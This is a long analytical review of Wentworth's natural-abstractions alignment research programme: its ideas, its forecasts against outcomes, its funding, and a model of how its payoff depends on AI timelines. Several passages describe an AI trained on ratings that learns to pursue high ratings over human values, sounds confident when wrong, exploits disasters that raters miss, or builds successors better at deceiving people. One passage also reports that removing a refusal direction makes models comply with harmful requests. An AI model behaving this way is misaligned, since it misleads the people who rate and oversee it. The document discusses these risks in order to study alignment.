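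*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests other goals. An AI could be aimed at the process by which people work out what they value, and help them complete it. It could also follow a rule called "Do What I Mean", translating each instruction into its own concepts in the way the speaker intended. According to the essay, this is almost certainly feasible for anyone who has learned to read a world model, because they would already know how to translate between human concepts and the AI's. But it is potentially dangerous, because the AI would serve the intentions of whoever gave the orders.

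### Alignment by default

If human concepts are natural, ordinary training might align an AI without any of this theory. Wentworth described that possibility in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020).

The essay distinguishes between containing a concept and making it easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no single variable in it represents trees. Networks that learn to predict images often do have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 per cent chance that networks trained to predict the world would end up with a simple representation of human values.

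Suppose developers then train such a network on people's ratings of its behaviour. The network already has a concept of human values, and using it is an easy way to score well, so training might make that concept the network's goal. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that both steps work is 7 to 14 per cent, which he rounded to about 10. He put the chance of long-term success at perhaps half that.

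The low odds come from the difference between what people value and what they rate highly. Yudkowsky points out that raters make systematic errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. If raters give too much credit to answers that sound confident, for example, an AI that learns to pursue high ratings will sound confident even when it is wrong. A more capable AI could find situations in which ratings and values differ far more, such as disasters that the raters never notice. The danger is that training first makes the AI pursue one of its own concepts, and that concept then applies to new situations in ways nobody intended.

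In 2020, Wentworth hoped that the ratings would be too noisy for the network to learn the raters' errors. A rough calculation shows why this is risky. Suppose one answer in a hundred sounds confident enough to mislead the raters, and this shifts their scores by as much as the usual random variation. On average, a model of the raters will then predict each rating about 0.007 bits better than a model of human values. If describing the raters' error takes 1,000 extra bits, an ideal learner will switch to the model of the raters after about 140,000 ratings, so collecting more data would make the outcome worse. But with too little data, the network can't tell that the ratings are about human values. Wentworth warned that there may be no amount in between that works.

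Trial and error doesn't remove the problem, because developers keep the systems that seem to do what they want, whether or not they actually do. Good behaviour in ordinary use is only weak evidence of success, because an AI that pursues what people value and one that pursues what people rate highly will behave the same way wherever the raters judge correctly.

Wentworth thought that alignment by default, if it worked, would be about the best outcome available. An AI that pursued real human values could design its successor without distorting those values, while one that had learned to look good would design a successor that was better at deceiving people. Developers could not reliably tell which kind they had. In 2023, he still expected the claim about natural abstractions to hold and the training on rewards to fail.

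### Love, humour and other human concepts

A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* doubted even the claim about concepts. Love, humour and probably consciousness may seem natural to people only because of how human minds work. The way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how their minds work. So the commenter thought an AI would need an indirect goal, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI is unlikely to learn that concept by itself, and even if it did, it would be hard to make that concept the AI's goal.

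Yudkowsky expects an AI to share human concepts for predicting nature, such as "electron", but to differ more on concepts about possible actions, and most on concepts that depend on the mind using them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no equivalent of "easy to understand". He thinks human values and corrigibility are mostly concepts of this last kind.

Wentworth agrees that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" the way people do. But an AI that needs to predict people might still have the concept, just as a biologist can understand what attracts a moth without being attracted to it. Researchers could then use the concept as part of a goal. Wentworth would also give the first powerful AI systems scientific and engineering tasks, such as running uploaded human minds. He thinks these tasks require few concepts of this kind. He now suspects that corrigibility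 may not depend on the AI's own mind.

His reply works best for the values people have now, because these affect what they do every day. What people would value after centuries of reflection has much less effect on what an AI could observe. One participant thought an AI would still need some idea of these future values, because people's values change in fairly coherent ways and it helps to anticipate what a growing child will come to care about. That is a reason to expect an AI to form a rough concept of where people's values are heading, but it may not be a safe goal for a powerful AI.

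### Errors at the edges of a concept

Even if an AI shares a concept with people, it may draw the boundary slightly differently. Its concept of a person might match ours for everyone alive today but exclude uploaded minds. A powerful planner searches a vast range of possibilities, so it may find the cases where the concepts differ.

Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Let U(p) be the true value of a plan and V(p) the AI's estimate, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If p is the best plan according to V, and q is the best according to U, then

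U(p) ≥ V(p) − ε ≥ V(q) − ε ≥ U(q) − 2ε

so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available, however hard it searches. Serious trouble requires an estimate that fails completely somewhere. Wentworth's example is the story of a Soviet factory that made useless tiny nails when planners counted its nails, and useless lumps of metal when they weighed them.

Even very rare errors can make an AI choose a bad plan. Suppose an AI chooses among a billion plans, the best of which is worth 100 points. It estimates nearly all of them correctly, but it gives a score of 150 to a thousand plans that are worthless. Someone picking at random would get one of these about once in a million tries, while an AI that considers every plan and picks the highest score will always choose one. Researchers therefore need to show that a concept works everywhere the AI might look, which testing on ordinary cases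 cannot do.

Wentworth's other reply relies on his comparison of concepts to clusters of points, which have no sharp borders. A reader answered that different training data would still give slightly different clusters, and that a cluster with many dimensions has a lot of edge. Geometry supports the second point. In a disc, about 10 per cent of the area lies in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius, but in a ball with a hundred dimensions, more than 99 per cent of the volume does. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help if the concepts people care about have few dimensions, but nobody has proved that they do.

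### Minds without a separate goal

Another commenter on the 2025 update thought that retargeting makes no sense because a mind's values are spread throughout it. The commenter's example was editing a person so that they prove the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved mathematics problem), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is simpler than human values, but it is hard to think of a small change to a brain that would produce it. After a century of research, neuroscientists might be able to make someone work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but over longer periods the person's habits, principles and relationships would take over again.

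A defender of retargeting replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have. If you planned how to run a rival's business, your plan would probably not be much worse than one for your own. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so whatever does their planning has to accept new goals all the time. An edit might use this ability to keep the planning fixed on one goal.

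The critic then imagined a mathematician alone on an island for 50 years, whose mind was edited at the start to make them work on one problem in number theory. To solve it, the mathematician must be free to ask new questions and follow the interesting ones, but someone with that freedom will eventually ask why they are working on this problem. Implanting false memories of a promised reward might keep them going, but if researchers could make the promise believable, they could probably offer a real reward instead. After several hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful that people could be retargeted towards well-defined research problems, working at perhaps a tenth of their full effort. Retargeting an AI towards human values would be harder, because the edit would have to last while the AI continued to develop.

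Researchers can already adjust some behaviour related to values in language models. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found a single direction in each model's activations that controlled whether it refused requests. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found similar directions for flattery, making up facts, and a trait they labelled "evil". They could strengthen or weaken each trait by pushing the activations along or against its direction, although this could also make the models less capable.

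These results give Wentworth's plan some support because simple edits had broad effects. But a direction that controls refusal may not be the model's concept of harm, and the researchers had decided in advance to use directions as their units. The experiments also changed how models answered requests, which is closer to the ten-minute edit than to giving an AI a new long-term goal. They don't show whether a capable planner has a separate goal that researchers could replace.

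### Whether abstraction is the main obstacle

Chan, Lang and Jenner also question how relevant the research is to alignment. They call the general argument that people's goals concern high-level things "only a vague motivation", but mention more specific benefits. A definition of abstraction might help researchers find concepts in networks faster, and knowing whether different minds share concepts would help them decide which approaches to pursue. They also cite the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, who argues that the work doesn't address the most important obstacles.

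Wentworth argues that researchers run into abstraction whichever obstacle they start from. Someone who wants to define a self-copying machine needs to say what counts as a copy, and someone who wants an AI to protect a tree faces the pointers problem. Even if AI systems turn out to have no separate search process, the theorem would still give researchers much better tools for interpreting neural networks.

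This is a good reason to study abstraction, but other obstacles may be just as large. Researchers who could read every concept in an AI would still need a way to make it pursue the right one. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue whatever goal its builders choose, even when it has a suitable concept. Wentworth shares this doubt, so his plan depends on retargeting or some other way of using an AI's concepts directly.

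## The programme's forecasts and its progress since 2021

Retargeting an AI's search requires a theory of abstraction that works on real networks, and Wentworth has publicly forecast when he would have one. He has reported on his plan every December since 2021, usually with dates or odds. The most recent report is *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), and the next is due in December 2026. The table compares his main forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

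| Date | Forecast or assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions by mid-2022 | Missed, and still missing |
| | A workable paradigm in about 5 years | Due in December 2026, but Wentworth had largely given up on a field-wide one by the end of 2024 |
| | Better than even odds that the plan works in time | Below 50% by the end of 2024 |
| | AGI in 10 to 15 years (median) | Not due until 2031 to 2036 |
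| December 2022 | Theory ahead of expectations, practice slightly behind | An important proof failed within about four months |
| | About 3 years for the core theory and 5 for putting it into practice, counting from 2021 | Core theory unfinished at the end of 2025 |
| | 40% chance that alignment researchers converge on decoding networks within 1 to 2 years | In Wentworth's view, they did not |
| | 20 to 30% chance of AGI in about 5 years | Not due until about the end of 2027 |
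| December 2024 | A 3 to 4 times gain in productivity needed to be on track | No such gain reported in 2025 |
| | An AI winter within a year or so, if people were overrating the newest models | No winter |
| December 2025 | Natural latents are a foothold, and the next one is unknown | Next report due in December 2026 |

### Why Wentworth expected quick results

In 2021, Wentworth described alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask or which tools to use. In *The Plan*, he predicted that this would change in about five years, based on the rate of progress at the time and a gut feeling about how close the ideas were. He expected to have a workable paradigm himself but was less sure that anyone else would adopt it.

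Wentworth saw two likely routes. The first was an instrument for measuring abstractions, later named a pragmascope, which he thought would do for alignment what the thermometer did for the study of heat. The second was selection theorems, which would describe the kinds of internal structure that evolution and training tend to produce. For example, organisms and neural networks both tend to divide into modules. An informal explanation is that modular solutions survive small changes better, and Wentworth wanted a proof that would also show when this explanation fails.

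Wentworth expected selection theorems to take him most of the way to his goal. By the end of 2023, he thought people working on singular learning theory had the right picture for this part of the research. Two years later, he and Lorell still described this part as wide open.

The obvious objection to Wentworth's programme in 2021 was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on the theory of agents for years and made slow progress. Wentworth replied that MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions because it wanted to design a safe AI, while he wanted to understand agents of every kind. For example, MIRI's researchers approached the problem of agents that build copies of themselves by studying formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw the problem as a first model of evolution, which he could check against real organisms. He expected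 the general theory to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data for it.

That was a sensible reason for optimism, but he has learned less from the data than he hoped. His work on the Game of Life, image generators and fluids produced few results he could use to correct the theory. The contrast with MIRI was also less sharp than he suggested, since Soares had pursued much the same idea there.

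### Progress against his own schedule

Wentworth's public odds allowed for the usual delays. Privately, he estimated in 2021 that the plan would take about eight years, with some overlap between theory and practice. On that schedule, he would finish around the end of 2029, at least two years before his median range for AGI. At the end of 2022, he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead, and he became somewhat more optimistic.

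This kind of progress is hard for the researchers themselves to judge. In December 2022, he reported several results, including a proof linking abstractions to exponential-family distributions, and he planned to program the algorithms it implied next. By March 2023, he had withdrawn the proof, so some of the theoretical progress that had seemed ahead of schedule had not been made.

Some of the delay in 2022 came from Wentworth's other commitments. He accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he later called a mistake. He also spent time training new researchers and writing introductory arguments. In his research, working out what to simulate took far longer than running a simulation, which took him days or at most a couple of weeks.

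The core theory was due around the end of 2024 on his private schedule. A year later, he and Lorell called natural latents "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory" and listed several large problems they did not yet know how to approach. The theory is therefore at least a year late, and the work of putting it into practice, for which he allowed five years, has produced little so far.

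Wentworth's forecast about other researchers also failed, though he had given it only a 40 per cent chance. He was hopeful in 2022 because interpretability research was growing fast and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the same problem as he had. He expected researchers to connect the inside of a network to structures in the world, but most of them studied language models without doing that. Someone else might still call the forecast partly correct, because interpretability research did keep growing. By the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that they would have to do more of the work themselves.

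That year, they estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. A reader of the 2025 update took the estimate to assume that AGI was about ten years away. If so, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at their existing pace, and they would have to work 10 to 20 times as fast to finish it in two or three years.

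### Wentworth's forecasts about AI

Wentworth based his 2021 estimate for AGI mostly on how often AI had surprised him over the previous decade. Around 2014, he told a professor that deep learning looked like earlier waves of enthusiasm, each of which ended in an AI winter, when interest and funding fell. He thinks this was right until 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It arrived before enthusiasm for the previous methods had died down, so there was no winter.

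In 2022, he thought that human-level AI was about one more advance of that size away. He put the chance of AGI in about five years at 20 to 30 per cent. The main way he could see this happening without a new advance was if many language models became more intelligent by working together, which he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance. If another year or two passed without a big advance, he planned to move his estimate later.

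By the end of 2024, OpenAI had released o1 and announced o3, models that reason at length before they answer. Wentworth's forecast now depended on whether such models, perhaps in their next generation, would be able to improve themselves in all areas without human help. If they could, he expected it to happen in two to three years. Otherwise, he thought AGI was about ten years away and an AI winter was likely within a year or so. He leaned towards the slower case, without much confidence.

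The winter didn't come, which is evidence for the faster case. Suppose he had given the slower case a 60 per cent chance, with a 70 per cent chance of a winter by now if it was true and no chance of one otherwise. The chance of the slower case would then fall to

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.31

These figures are only illustrative, and investors can stay enthusiastic about a technology for longer than is warranted. But the update is a concern for the programme, because the faster case implies self-improving AI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Wentworth and Lorell gave no new dates for AI in the 2025 update.

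### What the programme has produced

The programme's main product is the set of theorems about natural latents. They handle finite systems and approximation. They also work for any probabilistic model, whereas the earlier theorems needed a network of variables, as *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) points out. Wentworth thought the biggest omission was abstraction without uncertainty. For example, nothing about prime numbers is random, so the concept of a prime number doesn't summarise noisy observations. A 2024 version based on program lengths removes the need for probabilities, but nobody has shown that it accounts for mathematical concepts.

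Wentworth and Lorell also worked on the theory of agents in 2024. They published a simple coherence theorem, which describes when an agent's choices fit together as if it were pursuing a single goal. They also proposed a definition of corrigibility and a model of agents that settled Wentworth's most pressing questions about what sort of thing human values are. Their paper *Natural Latents* followed in 2025.

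Some of the best evidence that the theorems are sound comes from outside checks by Chan, Lang and Jenner and by Dovetail's participants, and from Eisenstat's similar result about matching concepts. This evidence doesn't show that the theorems are useful.

The programme still has no working instrument for measuring abstractions, and nobody has used the theory to align an AI. In 2021, Wentworth hoped to have a demonstration within about six months, so that engineers could apply it to interpretability while he moved on to other problems. He has since spent most of five years on the part of the work he expected to hand over.

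The reader who discussed the productivity estimate thought this was little progress for people who believed they were close to being on track. Wentworth was using a different standard when he wrote in 2024 that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. Both judgements could be right, because progress can be impressive for two people and still be much too slow.

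### Staff and funding

The Shallow Review's entry *Natural Abstractions* estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. It lists eight recent outputs, only one of which Wentworth and Lorell wrote. Another, the paper by Huh and colleagues on the Platonic hypothesis, came from outside the programme. If the field had been this size since 2021, it would have done 5 to 50 person-years of work.

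The early funding was small, at $85,000 across two grants for Wentworth, who was then working alone. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report includes $35,000 for him to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. In an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he said he was giving himself six months to concentrate on the project before deciding what to do next. The fund's *December 2021* report includes another $50,000 for his alignment research, which the fund recommended to a private donor instead of paying it from its own money.

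Wentworth has been more concerned about the shortage of people working on what he considers the central problems than about money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had given heavily to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. When a reader asked Wentworth whether this made him doubt that alignment researchers would later be able to afford enough computing power, he said it basically did not.

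### Why so few researchers joined

Wentworth gave his explanation in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. It begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems they can make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

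He illustrates this with two newcomers. Alice tries to work out how to make an AI reveal what it knows, even when its sensors give a false picture. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, but she has no results and moves to another subject. Bob has small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether those results make anyone safer.

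This kind of selection can shift a field towards easy problems even if newcomers don't prefer them. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60 per cent of those still working on hard problems give up, compared with 10 per cent of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones.

Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers notice the central difficulty, see nowhere to start, return to an easier question and then find a reason why the easier question matters. He believes that people need roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist to make progress, and he blames the field's reliance on effective altruism student clubs. He would recruit physicists and let them form a largely separate community. Two years earlier, he had thought that a training programme he taught on saved its participants at least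 three years, but by 2024 he had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

One reviewer of the article argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was mistaken about the trainees' technical backgrounds. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called his dismissal of mainstream research unfair and feared that it would make theoretical work harder to defend. Another participant in the discussion replied that an additional theorist would do more good than an additional mainstream researcher, because mainstream research already has far more people.

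A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* offered another explanation for the lack of recruits. MIRI had created and promoted this kind of theoretical research, and when it more or less admitted defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. This would have discouraged able researchers as much as anyone else. The timing also fits, since MIRI became openly pessimistic in the same years that Wentworth was hoping other researchers would join him.

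Another commenter argued that theoretical alignment researchers may themselves be choosing problems because they are easy to study. Physicists make progress partly because experiments show them when they are wrong, and theoretical alignment research mostly lacks such experiments. Elegant mathematics about simplified systems also leaves out the details that make real AI systems difficult. This is a fair criticism of the work on natural latents, whose best examples are gases, dice and coins.

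The story of Alice and Bob is the most persuasive part of the article because it doesn't depend on anyone being foolish. But Alice's experience would be the same whether her problem was valuable or impossible, so the story can't show that more people should have stayed with natural abstractions.

### How long other theories took

Wentworth compares his hoped-for instrument to the thermometer. People used good thermometers for more than a century before anyone could say exactly what they measured. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers by about 1714. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, William Thomson defined a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance in 1848, and Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865.

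Wentworth wants to prove a theorem first and then build an instrument from it. The history of heat, in which thermometers came before the theory, supports the critics who wanted more practical work early on. However, a thermometer needs only a liquid that expands as it warms, and nobody has found an equally simple effect that tracks abstractions.

Information theory is a closer match, because Wentworth cites it as the kind of mathematics he wants for alignment. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley published early ideas about measuring information in 1924 and 1928. Claude Shannon described his own work on the subject in a 1939 letter and published the full theory in 1948. Useful error-correcting codes appeared within about two years, but engineers had no practical code close to Shannon's limit for noisy channels until 1993. In his private schedule, Wentworth allowed about three years for the theory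 and five for its use.

He also cites the transistor to argue that putting a theory into practice is hard only the first few times. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a field-effect transistor in 1925. Researchers at Bell Labs tried and failed to build one in 1945, and John Bardeen's explanation of the failure helped lead to a working transistor of another kind in December 1947. A practical version of the field-effect design followed around 1960. The failed experiment taught people a great deal, as Wentworth and Lorell hoped their image editor would.

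These cases are weak evidence about how long a theory of abstraction will take. Information theory took 9 years from Shannon's letter to his paper, 24 from Nyquist's work to that paper, or 69 from Nyquist's work to codes that nearly reach Shannon's limit. The cases were also all chosen because they are well-known successes. A fair comparison would include attempts that produced admired mathematics but no agreed use. One of Wentworth's critics suggests string theory, which physicists still argue about after decades of work.

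The resources also differ. Bell Labs employed thousands of people and had telephone lines to test ideas on, while Wentworth and Lorell are only two people and have struggled to find a good test for theirs. But they can start from Shannon's theory and do calculations in an afternoon that would have taken him years.

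## How the payoff depends on the time available

A theory of abstraction may take decades to complete and apply, as information theory did. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive now range from next year to the second half of the century. Whether research on natural abstractions helps with alignment depends on which comes first, and the chance of success falls quickly as the time available shrinks.

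### A race in four stages

Suppose the research has four stages, and each can start only when the previous one is complete. Researchers finish the theory of natural abstractions, prove a theorem about how trained networks represent them, build an instrument that finds them in real systems, and use it to give an AI the right goal. Each stage takes five years on average, and very capable AI arrives after an average of *a* years. These numbers are invented, so the results are not a forecast.

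Suppose also that every wait is exponential, meaning that the chance of the event happening in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. Each stage is then a new race between the researchers and AI. The stage ends at a rate of 1/5 per year and AI arrives at a rate of 1/a, so the researchers win with probability

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/a) = a / (a + 5)

They have to win all four races, which gives

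P(theory first) = (a / (a + 5))⁴

If AI takes five years on average, the chance of winning each race is 50 per cent, and the chance of winning four in a row is about 6 per cent. The chance of winning four in a row rises to 41 per cent if AI takes 20 years on average, and to 62 per cent if it takes 40, which is ten times the chance with five years.

The payoff is this sensitive to the time available because the stages have to happen in order. If four teams could work on all of them at once, the chance would be 20 per cent with an average of five years and 78 per cent with an average of 40, which is only about four times as high. When the stages happen in order, every one of them also has to go well. A lucky breakthrough in one saves a few years, but the researchers still have to complete the others.

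Tripling the speed of research helps exactly as much as tripling the time available, because the chance of success depends only on the ratio of a, the average time until AI arrives, to the length of a stage. If that average is five years, tripling the speed raises the chance from 6 to about 32 per cent. Wentworth and Lorell said in 2024 that they needed roughly a threefold gain in productivity.

Even when AI is likely to arrive soon, most of the researchers' chance of success comes from cases where it arrives late. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly five years, they would have a 2 per cent chance of success. The 6 per cent figure is higher because it treats five years as an average, with a 14 per cent chance that AI takes more than ten years. About three quarters of the successes come from those cases.

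The model's assumption that every stage will eventually succeed is optimistic. If there is a 50 per cent chance that no such theory exists, all the figures halve. The figures may also be too low, because the programme has already made some progress. If natural latents count as a completed first stage, the chances for 5, 20 and 40 years rise to 13, 51 and 70 per cent.

### What an unfinished theory is worth

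So far, the model gives the researchers no credit unless they finish. Suppose instead that each completed stage is worth a quarter of the full value, even if AI arrives before the next one is done. With r standing for a/(a + 5), the expected value is

(r + r² + r³ + r⁴) / 4

The table compares this with a less generous assumption, that each of the first three stages is worth 5 per cent and the last is worth the remaining 85.

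| Average years until AI | Chance of finishing | Chance at triple speed | Value if each stage is worth 25% | Value if early stages are worth 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 9% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 54% | 40% | 24% |
| 20 | 41% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| 40 | 62% | 85% | 75% | 65% |

If each stage is worth a quarter of the total, having 40 years instead of 5 multiplies the value of the research by about three rather than ten. If the early stages are worth little, the extra time still multiplies it by nearly seven. Partial results therefore make the research much less dependent on time only if they are useful by themselves.

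The record so far suggests that the theorems about natural latents have little value, since they have not led to the interpretability tools that Wentworth hoped for in 2021. Later researchers might still find them useful, but theorems that explain systems such as gases would not help much with aligning an AI that arrives next year.

### Where to put the effort

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth wrote that his strategy hardly depended on timelines, and that he wouldn't change course much unless they fell to about 18 to 24 months. He expected to need less than a year to put together an alignment scheme from whatever people understood by then, and he allowed the rest for delays and a little testing. If timelines were longer than that, he thought even partial progress on the theory would be worth far more than anything else he could do.

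His reason was that researchers were too confused about alignment to recognise an improvement. He compared the available measures of progress to the range of a glider, which engineers could extend for years without getting closer to reaching the moon.

Wentworth's claim about which work to choose doesn't imply that his chances are the same on any timeline. The values in every column of the table fall steeply as AI gets closer. Theory could still be the best choice with five years left if nothing else is worth even 10 per cent. So Wentworth can accept that the stages are long, provided that partial results are valuable and the alternatives are nearly worthless.

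His rule also depends on someone noticing when two years remain. If AI is as unpredictable as in the model and takes five years on average, there is always a one in three chance that it is less than two years away. Wentworth said that if he learned AGI was two years off, he would spend a few months making his algorithms for finding abstractions more efficient and then mainly apply them to interpretability. He still doesn't have those algorithms, so anyone following this plan today would have to start from the theorems.

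MIRI also thought that most other alignment research avoided the central difficulties, but it drew a different conclusion. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to its end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) had already begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It kept its small team on the theory of agents but did not try to expand it.

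Short timelines don't fully explain this change. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take to reach AGI. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one forecast of 52. If the time until AGI is exponentially distributed with a median of 9 years, its mean is about 13 years, and the four-stage model gives the researchers a 27 per cent chance of finishing in time. For that chance to be only 1 per cent, each stage would have to take about 28 years. MIRI must therefore believe that the stages are much longer than in the model, that there are more of them, or that the known approaches won't work at all. It must also believe that partial results are worth little. This is consistent with MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), in which it hopes for a halt lasting "a very long time".

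One reader of the strategy update thought MIRI was too pessimistic about how long conceptual progress takes. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity and several other major results in a single year. Newton and Darwin also seemed to make sudden advances. If the reader is right, a few researchers with fresh assumptions might complete several stages at once.

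That is possible, but the examples are weak evidence about how long a stage takes. Darwin worked on his theory for about 20 years before publishing *On the Origin of Species*. The reader also chose people who succeeded, and nobody can count the researchers whose equally original ideas led nowhere. The argument supports recruiting people who think differently more than it supports expecting quick results.

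Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the clearest case for slow research in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He thinks nobody will solve alignment within five years, so he expects everyone to die if AGI comes that soon. He argues that people who can't do anything about that case should work on projects that would help if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. In what he stressed were rough guesses, he gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 per cent chance in the roughly 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075.

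Benson-Tilsen expected AGI to take this long because he thought it required several further insights about intelligence, many of which had to come in order. In his view, companies can quickly buy more computing power but cannot increase the supply of great original thinkers in the same way. He suggested modelling the wait for AGI with Erlang distributions, which describe the total time for several stages in a row, each with an exponentially distributed length.

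The researchers' chance of finishing first is even more sensitive to time if AGI also needs four equal stages. It is then 3 per cent if AGI takes 5 years on average, 50 per cent if it takes 20, and 83 per cent if it takes 40. The stages make AGI less likely to arrive very late, which lowers the researchers' chance in the 5-year case, and less likely to arrive very early, which raises it in the 40-year case.

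Benson-Tilsen's forecast looks much less plausible after the progress of 2026, but his argument about funding doesn't depend on it. Suppose 100 funders correctly agree that 70 per cent of the money should go to projects that help within ten years and 30 per cent to slower ones. If each funder supports the project it ranks highest, they will all choose fast projects and the slow ones will get nothing. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and funders see no good ones to support. To avoid this, funders have to consider what others are already funding.

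The four-stage model gives some support to his choice of 20 and 50 years. Making the research 10 per cent faster raises the chance of success by 1.3 percentage points if AI takes 5 years on average, 3.1 points if it takes 20, and 2.3 points if it takes 50. Extra speed makes the most difference between the extremes, because the researchers will probably fail anyway if they have only five years and probably succeed anyway if timelines are very long.

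More time also helps projects that compete with natural abstractions. Benson-Tilsen's favourite is making people more intelligent, and he argues that getting enhanced humans a year sooner could be almost as valuable as getting AGI a year later. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should enhance their own intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Someone who agrees with them could expect AI to take 50 years and still see little reason to fund today's theorists.

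People who favour experiments on current AI systems usually begin their argument with short timelines. If advanced AI arrives in three years, nearly all the researchers who can help are already working. If it takes 30 years, most of the people who will work on alignment are still at school, and they will have better tools. Today's researchers therefore have more influence over the outcome if it comes soon. Experiments on current systems can also quickly show researchers when they are wrong, and Wentworth and Lorell have found that kind of feedback hard to get.

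Lisa Thiergart made a related case in a dissenting note to MIRI's strategy update, where she argued that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for empirical work. She expected technical evidence of danger to persuade regulators and AI company leaders more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would. She also thought that, over the following one to three years, influencing those companies was more promising than hoping for strong regulation.

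The main weakness of leaving slow research to later researchers is that they may not catch up. If AI arrives in exactly 30 years, a four-stage programme that starts today has an 85 per cent chance of finishing in time. If the programme starts in ten years, the chance is 57 per cent, unless the later researchers work one and a half times as fast. They might well work that fast, but if the stages depend on one another, adding people to each stage will help less than in a field where everyone can work in parallel.

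Neglectedness also favours theory, at least at first sight. Suppose ten people work on theory and a thousand on near-term projects, and the speed of each kind of work is proportional to the number of people doing it. One more theorist speeds up theory by 10 per cent, which raises its chance of success by 1.3 percentage points if AI takes five years on average. One more person on near-term projects speeds them up by 0.1 per cent, which raises their chance of success by 0.02 points even if they have only one two-year stage. If both kinds of success are equally valuable, an extra person does about 60 times as much good by working on theory.

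This advantage shrinks if extra people barely speed up a sequence of insights, as Benson-Tilsen believes. That belief is a reason to start early, but it also makes recruitment less valuable, so his argument works best for supporting a few unusually good theorists over a long time. Many people already do near-term work, so preferring it requires believing that the theory's stages are too long for the time available, that its partial results are nearly useless, and that experiments on today's systems can make a very capable AI safer. Wentworth denies the last of these.

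### What forecasters expect

The shortest forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

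The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the project now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

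These forecasts depend heavily on one new estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that there might be mistakes in their modelling. They also checked the result in other ways. For example, they got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 by extending the recent trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, though the employees may be overestimating the help.

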